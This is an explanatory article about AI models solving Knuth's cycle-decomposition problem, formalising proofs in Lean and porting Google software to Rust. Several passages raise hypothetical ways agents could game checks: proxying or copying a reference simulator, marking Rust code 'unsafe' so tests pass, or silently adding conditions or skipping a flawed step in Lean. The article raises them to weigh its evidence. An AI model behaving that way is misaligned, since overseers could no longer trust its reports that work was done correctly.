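The task is to colour all 3m³ arrows red, blue or green so that the arrows of each colour form a single cycle that visits every point once and returns to its start. Mathematicians proved in 1982 that this is impossible for m = 2. Knuth had a solution for m = 3 and wanted a general one for every larger m. His friend Filip Stappers found solutions by computer for each m from 4 to 16, which made it likely that solutions exist for every m above 2 but did not provide a rule for finding them.

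For m = 3, there are 27 points and 81 arrows, so each of the three cycles needs 27 arrows. The obvious attempt, painting arrows that raise i red, those that raise j blue and those that raise k green, uses each arrow once but doesn't produce these cycles. The red route from 000 goes to 100, then 200, then back to 000, so the red arrows form nine loops of three points each rather than one cycle through all 27.

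### A rule for odd m

The rule that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found in February works for every odd m above 1. It uses the sum s = i + j + k, also counted so that m − 1 is followed by 0. At each point, the rule gives one arrow to each colour:

| Where the point is | Red raises | Blue raises | Green raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 and j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0, any other j | k | j | i |
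| s between 0 and m − 1, and i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| s between 0 and m − 1, any other i | j | i | k |
| s = m − 1 and i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1, any other i | j | k | i |

Suppose m = 3 and the red route starts at 000. There s = 0 and j = 0, so the second row applies and red raises k, which leads to 001. Now s = 1 and i = 0, so red raises j and reaches 011. At that point s = 2 and i = 0, so red raises k and reaches 012, where s is back to 0. Continuing in this way for all three colours gives the routes below. Each route runs down the first column, then down the next, and returns to 000 from the bottom of the last column:

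```
red     s = 0   000 012 021 111 102 120 201 210 222
        s = 1   001 010 121 112 100 220 202 211 022
        s = 2   011 020 101 122 110 221 200 212 002

blue    s = 0   000 111 222 012 120 201 021 102 210
        s = 1   010 121 202 022 100 211 001 112 220
        s = 2   110 221 002 122 200 011 101 212 020

green   s = 0   000 201 102 012 210 111 021 120 222
        s = 1   100 001 202 112 010 211 022 121 220
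        s = 2   101 002 212 110 011 221 020 122 200
```

Checking this takes two steps. First, every row of the table contains i, j and k once, so each arrow gets exactly one colour. Second, each route visits all 27 points before it returns to 000, so each colour forms a single cycle. The first step works for any m, but the second covers only m = 3.

To prove the second step for every odd m, Knuth looked at how the routes move between points with s = 0. Every arrow raises s by 1, so a route returns to s = 0 every m arrows. In the part of the red route where i = 0, each trip from one such point to the next raises k once, then raises j for m − 2 arrows, then raises k again, so k ends up 2 higher. For m = 5, k takes the values 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 at these points, so the route reaches every value of k. The same is true for any odd m. Knuth then checked that the route enters and leaves each group of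 points with the same i at the right places, and treated blue and green similarly.

The same calculation explains why the rule fails for even m. With m = 4, repeatedly adding 2 to k gives 0, 2, 0, 2 and never reaches 1 or 3. The red route from 000 goes through 001, 011, 021, 022, 023, 033 and 003, then returns to 000 after visiting only eight of the 64 points.

### How Claude found it

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's wording and told it to record every experiment in a file before starting the next. Claude found the rule in its 31st exploration, about an hour into the session.

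There are six ways to distribute three colours among the arrows at a point, so even for m = 3 there are 6²⁷, or about 10²¹, possible colourings. An early attempt to search through them was too slow. In exploration 15, Claude started to divide the grid into layers of points with the same s, which made searches much faster. Random searches then found solutions for m = 3 and m = 4 but did not reveal a general pattern. After exploration 25, Claude concluded that it needed "pure math."

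In exploration 27, Claude came close to a solution. It found three routes that each visited every point for every m it tested, from 3 to 9, but they conflicted at 3(m − 1) points, which is only 24 of the 729 points when m = 9. Claude could not remove the conflicts and later showed that this approach could not work. It then went back to a solution from exploration 20 and noticed that the choices in each layer depended on a single coordinate. This observation led to the general rule.

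Stappers had to restart Claude after errors and kept reminding it to update its notes. He also tested the rule for every odd m from 3 to 101. Knuth then wrote the proof, and Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, had formalised it by March 4.

Knuth calculated that Claude's rule is one of exactly 760 rules of the same general kind that work for all odd m. Maximilian Reitbauer soon found one that is simpler to compute, described in *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*. His rule uses only s and j. In every layer except the first and last, it paints the arrows that raise i, j and k in three fixed colours, as in the failed attempt above.

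### Even m

Claude got stuck on even m, and by the end of its first attempt could no longer write and run its search programs properly. On March 2, Knuth still described the even case as open. Two days later Ho Boon Suan, another friend of Knuth's, reported a rule for even m ≥ 8 written by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Ho had tested it for every even m up to 200 and for some larger values up to m = 2,000, where the grid has eight billion points. The rule was much more complicated than Claude's, and Ho expected it to be difficult to prove correct by hand.

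Ho then asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, for a proof. The result, *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), is 14 pages long, and Ho did not edit it. The proof also works with layers of equal s. The rule is very simple in all but two layers, where it joins short loops into full cycles.

To see how two loops can be joined, suppose one goes from A to B and back, and another from C to D and back. If A instead leads to D and C leads to B, they become one loop that runs from A to D to C to B and back to A. Joining loops is harder in Knuth's grid because each point has only three outgoing arrows, and changing one colour's route takes an arrow away from another colour.

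The proof covers every even m from 8 upwards, and Stappers's computer solutions had already covered 4 and 6. Together with the odd case, this settled Knuth's question for every m above 2. In the March 6 revision, Knuth announced that the even case was "no longer in doubt". *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (2026), also from March, gives an independent proof for every m above 2.

The same revision of Knuth's note reports another solution for even m. Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with GPT and Claude agents that shared data, found a rule that Knuth called elegant and considerably simpler than the earlier one. Aquino-Michaels checked it by computer for even m up to 2,000, but no one had proved that it worked for all larger values.

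### Why the tests were not enough

Knuth found 11,502 possible cycles for m = 3 and tried to extend each to larger odd grids by a fixed recipe, which treats 0 and m − 1 as special values and handles everything in between the same way. For m = 5, one of the extended routes returned to its start after visiting only 75 of the 125 points. Of the original cycles, 1,012 still worked for m = 5, but only 996 of these also worked for m = 7, so testing only m = 3 and m = 5 would have missed 16 failures.

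The remaining 996 work for every odd m. Testing 3, 5 and 7 is therefore enough within this family, but Knuth could not have known that from the tests alone.

Failures can also first appear at much larger values of m. For example, a rule for even m might increase k by 2,003 between one visit to a layer and the next. The route would then reach every value of k only if 2,003 and m had no common factor. Since 2,003 is prime, the rule would pass a test on every even m up to 2,000 and first fail at m = 4,006. A simple rule is unlikely to involve such a large number, so Aquino-Michaels had good reason to trust the results up to 2,000, although those tests left infinitely many grids unchecked.

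### What Google's teams added

Google's harness produced the missing proof for Aquino-Michaels's rule, in a draft that Lin and colleagues say is 46 pages long. In a later note, Brenner, Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff introduced a second simple rule for even m, and the harness drafted a 75-page proof of that rule too. Lin and colleagues do not say whether people or agents found the second rule.

These are the main constructions so far:

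| Works for | Who or what found the rule | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Odd m | Claude Opus 4.6, guided by Stappers | Knuth, later formalised in Lean |
| Odd m, simpler rule | Reitbauer | Reitbauer, using GPT and Claude |
| Even m from 8 | GPT-5.3-Codex, prompted by Ho | GPT-5.4 Pro, 14 pages |
| Even m, simpler rule | Aquino-Michaels, with GPT and Claude agents | Google's harness, 46 pages |
| Even m, second simple rule | Not specified | Google's harness, 75 pages |

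The simpler rules have the longer proofs. A rule can be short to write down and still create many cases. Lin and colleagues explain that these rules have exceptions at the edges of the grid, and a proof has to track how the exceptions affect one another for every even m at once. Long Proof suits this kind of argument because it can give each case its own section. But the length may also reflect how the harness writes, since GPT-5.4 Pro's proof for a more complicated rule took only 14 pages. The drafts are good evidence that the harness can keep a very long argument organised, but weaker evidence that the problem needed one.

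In its August post, Google says the teams "solved" Knuth's conjecture and that the result was "verified in Lean with 40+ page proofs". A Lean check is especially useful here because few people would want to search 46 pages of cases for a mistake. It is unclear from the post whether Lean also checked the 75-page proof, though "40+" fits the shorter one better.

Google's teams proved that a new rule works, and gave what is apparently the first proof that Aquino-Michaels's similar rule always works. Saying they "solved" the problem gives the wrong impression, because Knuth had asked for a way to divide the arrows for every m above 2, and one already existed, with proofs, by March 6. The teams also weren't the first to find a simple rule for even m. Their Lean proof of the even case probably wasn't the first either, since *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (May 2026) extends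 the result to grids of any dimension and includes a Lean proof for even m in three dimensions.

Lin and colleagues at Google describe the work more carefully than the post does. They mention GPT-5.4 Pro's earlier proof and present the Knuth project as a case study in writing long proofs, separate from their five new theorems. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *FormalConjectures.Paper.ClaudesCycles*, which states the problem in Lean, lists the even case as open, as Knuth's note did before its March 6 revision.

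The earlier solutions also make it harder to judge how original the agents' work was. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof had been on Knuth's website since March, and its method of following a route from layer to layer might well help with other rules. Lin and colleagues mention turning off internet access for the unit-distance problem, but not for this one. Even if the agents read the earlier proof, they could not simply have copied it, because the simpler rules produce different routes through the grid and need their own arguments.

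## Can the teams check proofs that people have written?

Google's AI tools have found mistakes in human-written proofs that human reviewers had missed, but most of the evidence comes from tools other than /teamwork. The main result for /teamwork is a Lean version of the proof of the Weil conjectures, which mathematicians proved decades ago.

Agents can review an existing proof informally, reading it as a referee would and looking for gaps, or they can formalise it by translating the theorem and its proof into Lean. A review takes much less work, but its result is only an opinion. Lean is far stricter, but agents can produce a valid Lean proof without noticing that the published proof was wrong.

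### Two ways to check the same proof

Suppose a mathematician publishes the faulty proof from the Long Proof example, concluding that n²(n² − 1) is always a multiple of 12 because it is a multiple of both 2 and 6. A reviewing agent might spot the bad step and suggest a repair, or it might miss the error because the theorem is true.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and one is wrong. If a reviewer catches a wrong step 90% of the time but also objects to 3% of correct steps, it will usually flag the real mistake, along with about three correct steps. An expert can take hours to work out which objection is right.

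In Lean, the faulty step looks like this, where 2 ∣ a means that a is a multiple of 2:

```
∀ a : ℕ, 2 ∣ a → 6 ∣ a → 12 ∣ a
```

No agent can prove this statement, because it is false. An agent can instead disprove it with the counterexample a = 6, which Lean can confirm.

But if the agents' only goal is to prove the theorem, they may never try this step. Whether n²(n² − 1) is a multiple of 12 depends only on the remainder when you divide n by 12, so they could prove the theorem by checking the 12 possible remainders, without using the paper's argument. Lean would accept their proof, and nobody would learn that the paper's proof was wrong.

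*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) makes a similar distinction between formalisation as working carefully through every part of an argument and formalisation as just obtaining code that verifies the final statement. Checking somebody's proof requires something closer to the first.

| Problem in a paper | Informal review | Formalisation in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| A step does not follow | May find it | Finds it if the agents follow the paper's own argument |
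| A theorem leaves out a necessary condition | May find it | Finds it, unless the agents add the condition without reporting it |
| The paper relies on an earlier theorem that is false | Finds it only if the reviewer doubts the earlier theorem | Finds it if the agents formalise the earlier theorem too, but not if they assume it |
| The result is not new | May find it | Cannot find it |

### Informal review and Deep Review

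The best-documented mistake that a Google model found by reading is in a cryptography preprint. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, February 2026) describes the case. The preprint claimed a major breakthrough in building SNARGs from learning with errors, a standard assumption in cryptography. A SNARG is a short certificate that lets others check that a computation was correct without repeating it.

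The preprint's definition required perfect consistency, meaning that a certain property always holds, but its construction only achieved statistical consistency, which allows rare exceptions. A proof that relies on the property always holding can fail because of those exceptions. Woodruff and colleagues call the flaw fatal and say that initial human review missed it.

When simply asked for a review, the model tended to make superficial comments, so the researchers had it write a review, check its own findings for anything it had made up, and then refine the argument. This resembles the cycle of proposals and criticism in Long Proof, except that one model does every step.

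Successful case studies cannot show how often the model raises false objections. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* mentions the discovery alongside a test of Google DeepMind's research AI on 700 open problems, where most of its answers were wrong. Solving open problems is a different task from reviewing proofs, but the result is a reason to check the model's objections.

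Google had already tried AI reviews on a larger scale. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025), in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, describe a trial for authors submitting to the STOC 2026 conference. More than 80% of participants opted in, and 97% found the feedback helpful and would use the tool again. These figures come from PulseAugur's *Google's Gemini AI offers automated feedback to theoretical computer scientists*, a machine-written summary of Google's post. The tool found problems ranging from typos to critical bugs in proofs.

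The 97% is encouraging, but it does not measure accuracy. An author who received nine mistaken objections and one that saved the paper would probably still call the feedback helpful. The share of objections that authors accepted as correct would be a better measure, but the summary does not include it.

*Improving the academic workflow* (Yoon and Pfister, April 2026) introduced ScholarPeer, another Google reviewing agent, which evaluates academic papers in general.

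Google opened the Deep Review tool to outside users alongside /teamwork in November. Google Research advertises it on its website as providing "detailed AI feedback on complex documents", and KIberblick reports that users get two free runs a week. Deep Review has its own page there, while /teamwork runs inside Antigravity.

Deep Review does roughly the same job as /teamwork's Critic, but on a document the user already has. A mathematician could use Deep Review to find the doubtful passages in a long paper, then ask a /teamwork team to formalise the lemmas those passages depend on. That would take far less work than formalising the whole paper, and the mathematician would not have to rely on a model's opinion about the most doubtful steps.

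### Formalising classic theorems

Until recently, formalising a major theorem took years. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised a theorem from the mathematician Peter Scholze's work, took about 18 months of community effort. A project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, has funding for five years.

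In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that AI systems had become much better over the summer at checking proofs that people have written. In early September, Anthropic announced that a group of agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. Experts concluded that the formalisation worked.

By November 9, Anthropic had reduced the time to 30 hours. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that the new run used 1,000 agents, compared with dozens in September. If all 1,000 worked the whole time, they used 30,000 agent-hours. The September run would have needed about 114 agents working for all 11 days to match that, so the faster run may have used more computing time in total.

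Google's Weil result came a few days later. The Weil conjectures are about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. In arithmetic modulo 5, for example, the only numbers are 0 to 4, and 4 + 1 gives 0. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 has eight solutions there. That count is enough to calculate the number of solutions in larger number systems built from this one. The next system has 25 numbers, and the equation has 26 solutions there. The conjectures describe patterns like this for a very broad class of equations in any number of variables. Pierre Deligne published the last part of the proof in 1974.

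*谷歌宣布扩展Antigravity多智能体系统，其Teamwork-LEAP完成韦伊猜想形式化* (2026), a brief item on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that Google's Teamwork-LEAP system formalised the Weil conjectures with about 28,800 calls and 1.8 million lines of Lean. That is about 130 times as much code as in the proof of Hadwiger's conjecture in three dimensions, but less than twice as many calls as in Google's operating-system run. The average of more than 60 lines per call seems high, since agents usually make many failed attempts, so a "call" here may include more than one request to a model.

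The item is weak evidence for such a large result. Its publisher labels it as AI-generated, and it doesn't mention any errors in the original proofs or any experts who examined the Lean code. Even checking the formal statement would take an expert, because the definitions it uses are advanced mathematics.

Google was probably not the first to formalise the Weil conjectures. Quanta Magazine had reported on November 11 that the startup Axiom Math had formalised them, and that independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's formalisations. Having two versions could help catch translation mistakes. If someone proved in Lean that Google's statement and Axiom's are equivalent, a mistake could survive only if both teams had made it.

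Axiom also provides the best figures on errors in published work. It says that while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors in 47 papers that specialists had relied on for years. All the errors were minor and correctable, and the main theorem still holds.

Formalisation can also settle doubts about a theorem. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. By November 10, 2026, Lean had verified it.

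Lean sometimes verifies a later account of a proof rather than the original. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) follows a 2007 monograph by John Morgan and Gang Tian, not Grigori Perelman's original papers. The monograph explains the proof together with the background it needs, so using it is sensible if the aim is to confirm the theorem. But if an original paper skipped a step that a later book filled in, formalising the book would not reveal the gap.

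In May, Meta presented an earlier automatic formalisation system, *AutoformBot* (2026), which used thousands of agents to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Quanta Magazine describes the result as "riddled with errors". According to slides about the project hosted by the French computing network Groupe Calcul (2026), an expert or another language model has to check separately whether the code is faithful to the book.

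### Checking thousands of papers

In December 2026, Google DeepMind released Formal Papers, a collection of research papers that AI had translated into Lean. An outside count on December 5 found 27,939 papers, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026). Gemini 4 did at least part of the work. Press accounts of the project do not mention /teamwork, so the results are evidence of what Google's models can do, but not necessarily of what these teams can do.

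The records for 1,109 papers, about 4% of the total, list "refuted key results". 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) explains that when the AI could not prove a claim, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean verify it.

One refuted claim comes from a paper on Bayesian learning. Some of the paper's arguments relied on the unstated assumption that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits the data, always reaches a lowest value. The AI gave a counterexample, a curve that keeps falling towards 0 but never reaches it, as e⁻ˣ does when x grows. The assumption affected several theorems, so the AI added the missing condition and proved corrected versions.

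In a 2026 paper on quantum computing, /teamwork found four possible discrepancies in the statements and the setup of the algorithm. It also wrote corrected versions. According to the project's notes, the paper's algorithm and its conclusions about running time still hold.

The 4% is not an error rate, because a counterexample refutes only the Lean version of a claim, which may differ from the claim intended in the paper. Radar Digital reports that Google DeepMind warns against treating discrepancies as errors in the papers, since they can also come from implicit assumptions, mathematical conventions or mistakes in translation.

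The proofs that passed also need some caution. Papers often rely on major theorems that nobody has added to the project's library. The project calls these "megatheorems" and lets its proofs assume them as axioms. If the AI leaves out a condition when it writes down a megatheorem, the axiom may be false, and Lean may accept a proof of a false result. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* lists the wording of megatheorems among the things people still need to verify.

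Such assumptions were common in a much smaller project. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) formalised the main theorems and proofs of five STOC papers and had human experts validate the results. Three of the five proofs used axioms beyond Lean's own.

At least one author has confirmed a mistake that Formal Papers found. Zeilberger (2026), whose 2018 paper is in the collection, wrote that the formalisation had identified a faulty step in the proof of a lemma, along with an easy fix. The referees had missed the mistake, probably because they believed the lemma, which was true, and read the passage too quickly. Zeilberger found some of the Lean code sloppy but called this kind of project "undeniably useful".

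That lemma was true, so the AI had no false claim to refute, and the paper may not be among the 1,109. The count may therefore leave out many faulty proofs of true statements. It may also include correct papers that the AI mistranslated.

Authors could help settle how many of the flags are real, but 新智元 reports that the project's records are labelled "not-contacted", meaning that Google DeepMind has not yet approached them. Reliable answers about 100 randomly chosen flagged papers would be enough to estimate the share with real errors to within about 10 percentage points.

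## What have the teams done with software?

Most of the teams' software work has been on existing programs. The teams translated an operating system kernel and a video decoder from C++ into Rust and improved two open-source libraries. Their main new program since the small operating system in May is a processor simulator, which Google could compare with real hardware.

### A simulated processor

A processor simulator is a program that imitates a chip. Engineers use simulators to run software for chips that don't exist yet, and to find out whether a design change would make a chip faster before paying to manufacture it. The team's simulator imitates a RISC-V processor. RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic operations a processor can carry out, and anyone may build chips that use it without paying for a licence.

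A good simulator produces the same results as the chip and predicts how many clock cycles the chip would need. The team built its simulator in two stages and compared it step by step with a reference simulator that the agents could not access.

Wrong results are fairly easy to trace because both simulators run the same program and a script compares their registers after every instruction. Registers are the few places where a processor stores the numbers it is working on. If the registers first differ after instruction 4,182,310, the fault is probably in how the new simulator handles that instruction or one shortly before it.

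Agents with access to the reference could have copied its code. They could also have written a program that only passed each instruction to the reference and returned its answer, which would have matched perfectly.

According to Google, the finished simulator boots MIT's small teaching operating system, xv6, to a shell where a user can type commands. To get that far, xv6 has to set up memory, respond to interrupts and switch between programs, and a single wrong memory address can crash it. Booting xv6 tests the simulator's timing much less strictly, because the system would probably still start if the simulator miscounted the cycles.

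Timing errors are also harder to trace, because the simulated processor works out of order. When an instruction has to wait for data from memory, the processor starts later instructions that don't need that data. Suppose a program loads a number a from memory, adds 1 to it, multiplies b by c, and adds 1 to the product. A load takes 10 cycles, a multiplication takes 3 and an addition takes 1, and the processor can start one instruction per cycle. If each instruction had to wait for the one before it, the program would take 15 cycles. Out of order, it takes 11. The last column shows a faulty simulator in which a multiplication takes 4 cycles:

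```
                         Real chip       Faulty simulator
load a                   cycles 1–10     cycles 1–10
multiply b by c          cycles 2–4      cycles 2–5
add 1 to the product     cycle 5         cycle 6
add 1 to a               cycle 11        cycle 11
```

The chip and the faulty simulator both finish in cycle 11, so this program cannot reveal the fault. Without the two instructions that involve `a`, the chip would take 4 cycles and the simulator would take 5, an error of 25%.

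Google reports that the team's simulator had an error of 0.71% in cycle counts against hardware, on programs the agents had not seen. For a program that takes a million cycles on the chip, that is 7,100 cycles too many or too few. A count that is 7,100 too high could come from adding one cycle to each of 7,100 multiplications, adding ten cycles to each of 710 loads, or overcounting by 50,000 cycles in one place and undercounting by 42,900 in another.

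To tell such cases apart, engineers write tiny programs that use one feature heavily, such as a chain of 1,000 multiplications that each need the previous result. The chip in the example would take 3,000 cycles for this chain, and the faulty simulator would take 4,000.

The 0.71% is more convincing because the final measurement used unseen programs. Agents that knew the right totals could have adjusted the simulator to fit them. But Google's summary does not define "cycle alignment error". If the figure is an average in which positive and negative errors cancel, a simulator that was 10% too slow on one program and 10% too fast on another could score 0%. When an engineer uses the simulator to compare two chip designs, errors that vary from program to program can make the worse design look better.

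### Translating old programs into Rust

C and C++ let a program read or write outside the memory it was meant to use. Attackers can exploit such mistakes to take over a computer, and by a common estimate they cause about 70% of critical security flaws in C and C++ software. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could make these mistakes, and a Rust program normally stops if it tries to read past the end of a list. Companies have known this for years, but translating a large program by hand takes so long that they have mostly left old code alone.

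Google designed the Rewrite pattern for this kind of job. Its rule that a module has to wait until its dependencies compile sets the order of the work. In an invented image viewer, the dependencies might be:

| Module | Needs |
|---|---|
| File reader | Nothing |
| Colour tables | Nothing |
| Decoder | File reader and colour tables |
| Display | Decoder |

Two Workers can translate the file reader and the colour tables at the same time. The decoder has to wait for both, and the display has to wait for the decoder. If a Worker started with the decoder, it would have to guess how the Rust file reader would report the end of a file. It might expect an empty result where the reader returned an error. Once the reader exists, the compiler can find many such mismatches immediately.

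Some programs have no such order. In a kernel, the part that manages memory may need to pause a program while data arrives, and the part that pauses programs needs memory to keep track of them. Agents have to translate such modules together, or first redesign them so that one no longer depends on the other.

The team has to use the original tests unaltered, and these are usually in the old language, so each new module has to accept calls from C++ as the old one did. This takes extra code, but it lets the program run while partly translated. If the program breaks just after the team replaces the decoder, the agents know where to start looking.

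#### Zircon

Zircon is the kernel of Fuchsia, an operating system that Google has installed on some of its smart displays. A kernel controls the hardware and divides memory and processor time among programs, so a fault in it can affect everything on the device.

KIberblick reports that a quarter of Zircon was already in Rust and that the agents translated the remaining C++ in two weeks. The resulting 800,000 or so lines of Rust pass all the kernel's unit tests (tests of small parts of a program) and boot on ARM processors, the type found in most phones. On September 30, Kavukcuoglu had said that the original was more than 800,000 lines of C and C++. The translation may be about as long as the code it replaced, or one of the accounts may have given the figure for the wrong language.

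At least part of the port is public. In *Porting Zircon (Fuchsia OS's kernel) C++ code to Rust* on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, s314 linked to it in Google's public source code. It is unclear how much of the Rust that existed before those two weeks was written by AI rather than people.

Translating 800,000 lines in two weeks means averaging about 40 lines a minute, day and night. The model used, Gemini 4 Argon, can write up to a million tokens in one answer, compared with 64,000 before. At roughly ten tokens per line, a million tokens is about 100,000 lines, so the translation would have needed at least eight full answers even if the model had made no mistakes.

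People cannot check code at that rate. A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need almost 2,700 hours for the whole translation, well over a working year. Kavukcuoglu wrote that Google puts the kernel code through automated and manual audits and tests it in an emulator before using it in production. The two weeks cover only producing a kernel that passes its tests, and the audits could easily take longer than the translation.

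Passing the unit tests and booting are good evidence that most of the translation works. They are weaker evidence that the new kernel handles rare situations correctly, such as running out of memory just as two programs start. They also provide little evidence about whether it is safer than the old one.

Kernel code sometimes has to access hardware directly, and Rust allows this only in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee that the program uses memory correctly. An agent struggling to fix compiler errors could mark more code as unsafe, and the tests would still pass. If most of the 800,000 lines were unsafe, the translation would have achieved very little. The share of unsafe code would be one of the most useful figures Google could publish about the port.

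Safe Rust code can still behave incorrectly. A program on Zircon reaches an object, such as a block of memory, through a handle that records what the program may do with that object. If the translated kernel let a program write to memory that its handle only allowed it to read, the code could be valid Rust and still have a serious security flaw. The original tests would catch this only if one of them checked for it.

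#### libgav1

libgav1 is Google's decoder for AV1, a format for compressed video. The AV1 standard specifies the exact output for every valid file, so the team could decode the same videos with the old and new versions and compare every bit.

Tiny differences matter in video because most frames are stored as changes to earlier ones. Suppose the standard requires a decoder to round up to 101 when it averages two pixels with brightness 100 and 101. If a translation rounds down to 100, the error is too small to notice at first, but later frames may copy that pixel and average it again, so the error can spread until the picture is visibly wrong.

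The agents' first Rust version had no such errors, but it ran four times slower than the original. KIberblick does not explain why. A likely reason is that the original relied heavily on SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. Kavukcuoglu reports that the agents replaced 32,000 lines of SIMD code in assembly, a language in which programmers choose each processor instruction themselves. Brightening 16 pixels shows the difference:

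```
Ordinary code             SIMD code

repeat 16 times:          load 16 pixels
    load one pixel        add 5 to all 16
    add 5                 store 16 pixels
    store it
```

The ordinary code takes 48 instructions, not counting those that run the loop, while the SIMD code takes three. Rust's checks against reading past the end of a list may also have slowed the ordinary code.

The agents then received profiling tools and a speed target, which gave them a reason to keep working on code that already passed its tests. A profiler measures how much time a program spends in each function. If one function takes 60% of the time, making it five times faster cuts the total by 48%. The same improvement to a function that takes 1% of the time saves only 0.8%. Without a profiler, an agent would have trouble telling which function was which in a program of this size. (KIberblick puts the Rust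 version at about 170,000 lines, while 雷峰网 gives that figure for the C++ original.)

The final version is 20 to 30% faster than the original, which makes it about five times as fast as the agents' first attempt. 雷峰网 reports that it beats the hand-written assembly as well as the C++. That is impressive because programmers usually write assembly only where they think compiled code would be too slow.

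Kavukcuoglu also reports that the agents' code is 2.7 times faster than an earlier Rust port by people. If this figure is for the same version and similar videos, the human port ran at a little under half the speed of the original, and the agents' first attempt ran at about half the speed of the human port. With the same model, the agents would then have gone from writing much slower code than the human programmers to writing much faster code. But the people who wrote the earlier port may not have had a speed target or as much time.

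#### Other translations

Kavukcuoglu lists re2, Google's library for finding patterns in text, among the other programs that agents are rewriting. Google's security team has used an automated AI process to translate giflib, a C library for GIF images, into Rust. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the translation kept the original's speed, but the project showed that AI translations still need human oversight.

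In differential fuzzing, a program generates many odd or damaged files, runs both versions of the software on each one and compares the results. This can cover cases that a test writer might not think of, and it would be a useful addition to the original tests in the Rewrite pattern.

A tool that only looks for differences can't determine which version is right. If a damaged image makes the C library write outside its memory, the Rust version should behave differently, for instance by rejecting the file, but the tool would report this improvement as a fault. Somebody has to decide which differences to keep, and a team told to match the old program exactly might remove differences that should stay.

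### Changing libraries that other programs use

Eigen is a C++ library for calculations with vectors and matrices, used in machine learning and robotics among other fields. The agents added SIMD fast paths to it, which are shortcuts for common, easy cases. Eigen has to handle matrices whose entries are scattered around memory, but if the entries lie next to each other, a fast path can process many at once.

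Shortcuts like this often fail on edge cases. If the SIMD code handles 16 entries at a time and a vector has 18, the code must handle the last two separately. If an agent left out that step, a test that used only vectors of length 16, 32 and 64 would not catch the error.

The agents could not always require identical output either, as they had with libgav1. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. SIMD code often changes the order of additions, so a reviewer has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

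ParlayHash is a hash table that many parts of a program can use at once. A hash table stores each item under a key and uses the key to calculate where to look for the item. The agents doubled how fast ParlayHash can insert items and reduced its memory use by 25%.

Improving both speed and memory use is unusual. Programmers can often make a hash table faster by giving it more memory, because fewer items land in the same place when there is more empty space. The agents must have found some waste in the design, or a better way to organise it.

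How much a user gains depends on the program. If a program spends 10% of its time inserting items, doubling the insertion rate saves 5% of its running time. The memory saving may matter more, since a table that shrinks from 40 to 30 gigabytes might fit on a cheaper machine. Google's summary has no figure for lookups, which many programs perform far more often than insertions.

Google reports that it "landed" both changes upstream, so they are now in the libraries' main versions and available to all users. Acceptance is a useful sign of quality because a project's maintainers have to maintain the code afterwards. But the summary doesn't name the reviewers, and Google employees have long been among Eigen's main developers, so Eigen's review may not have been fully independent of Google.

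#### TPU kernels and very large graphs

Google Research's November post also links to an account of work with Gemini 4 Argon on TPU kernels and trillion-edge graphs. TPUs are chips that Google designs for AI. A kernel here is a short program that performs one operation on such a chip, like multiplying two matrices. AI models repeat the same few operations constantly, so even a 5% faster kernel can save a lot of money.

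Kernels should suit a team of agents well because they are short, their results can be checked against a slower version, and their speed is easy to measure. Writing a fast one is still difficult because the best way to arrange the computation depends on details such as how much data fits in the chip's fastest memory, so agents may need to try hundreds of versions.

A graph is a network of points joined by links, called edges. If a program stores each edge as two eight-byte numbers, a trillion edges take up 16 terabytes. That is far more than most computers can hold in working memory, so the program has to divide the graph among many machines, which spend much of their time sending each other messages.

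This makes testing expensive. A graph with a million edges takes only 16 megabytes, but a program that runs well on a laptop can be very slow when every step involves hundreds of machines. Agents working on such a program need access to a large cluster or a good model of how one behaves. It is unclear how much the Argon work improved the kernels or the graph programs, or whether Google now uses the results.

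### An overnight run without a team

Google's *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes in more detail how reviewers treated an agent's code. The work used not /teamwork but /goal, another Antigravity command, which keeps an agent working on one goal until it has finished. The result is therefore evidence about the model and the review process, not about teams.

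The task was to speed up Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework for building agents. It has about 205,000 lines of Python in nearly 800 files. Argon's instructions were to make ADK "add no noticeable overhead to any agent", leave the public interface unchanged, and support each change with a test.

Argon made two attempts:

| | First run | Overnight run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 2 hours | 11 hours |
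| /goal | Off | On |
| Maintainers' guidelines | Not provided | Provided as files |
| Unit tests run | 216 | All 16,892 |
| Speed measurements in the final description | Missing | Requested in the prompt |

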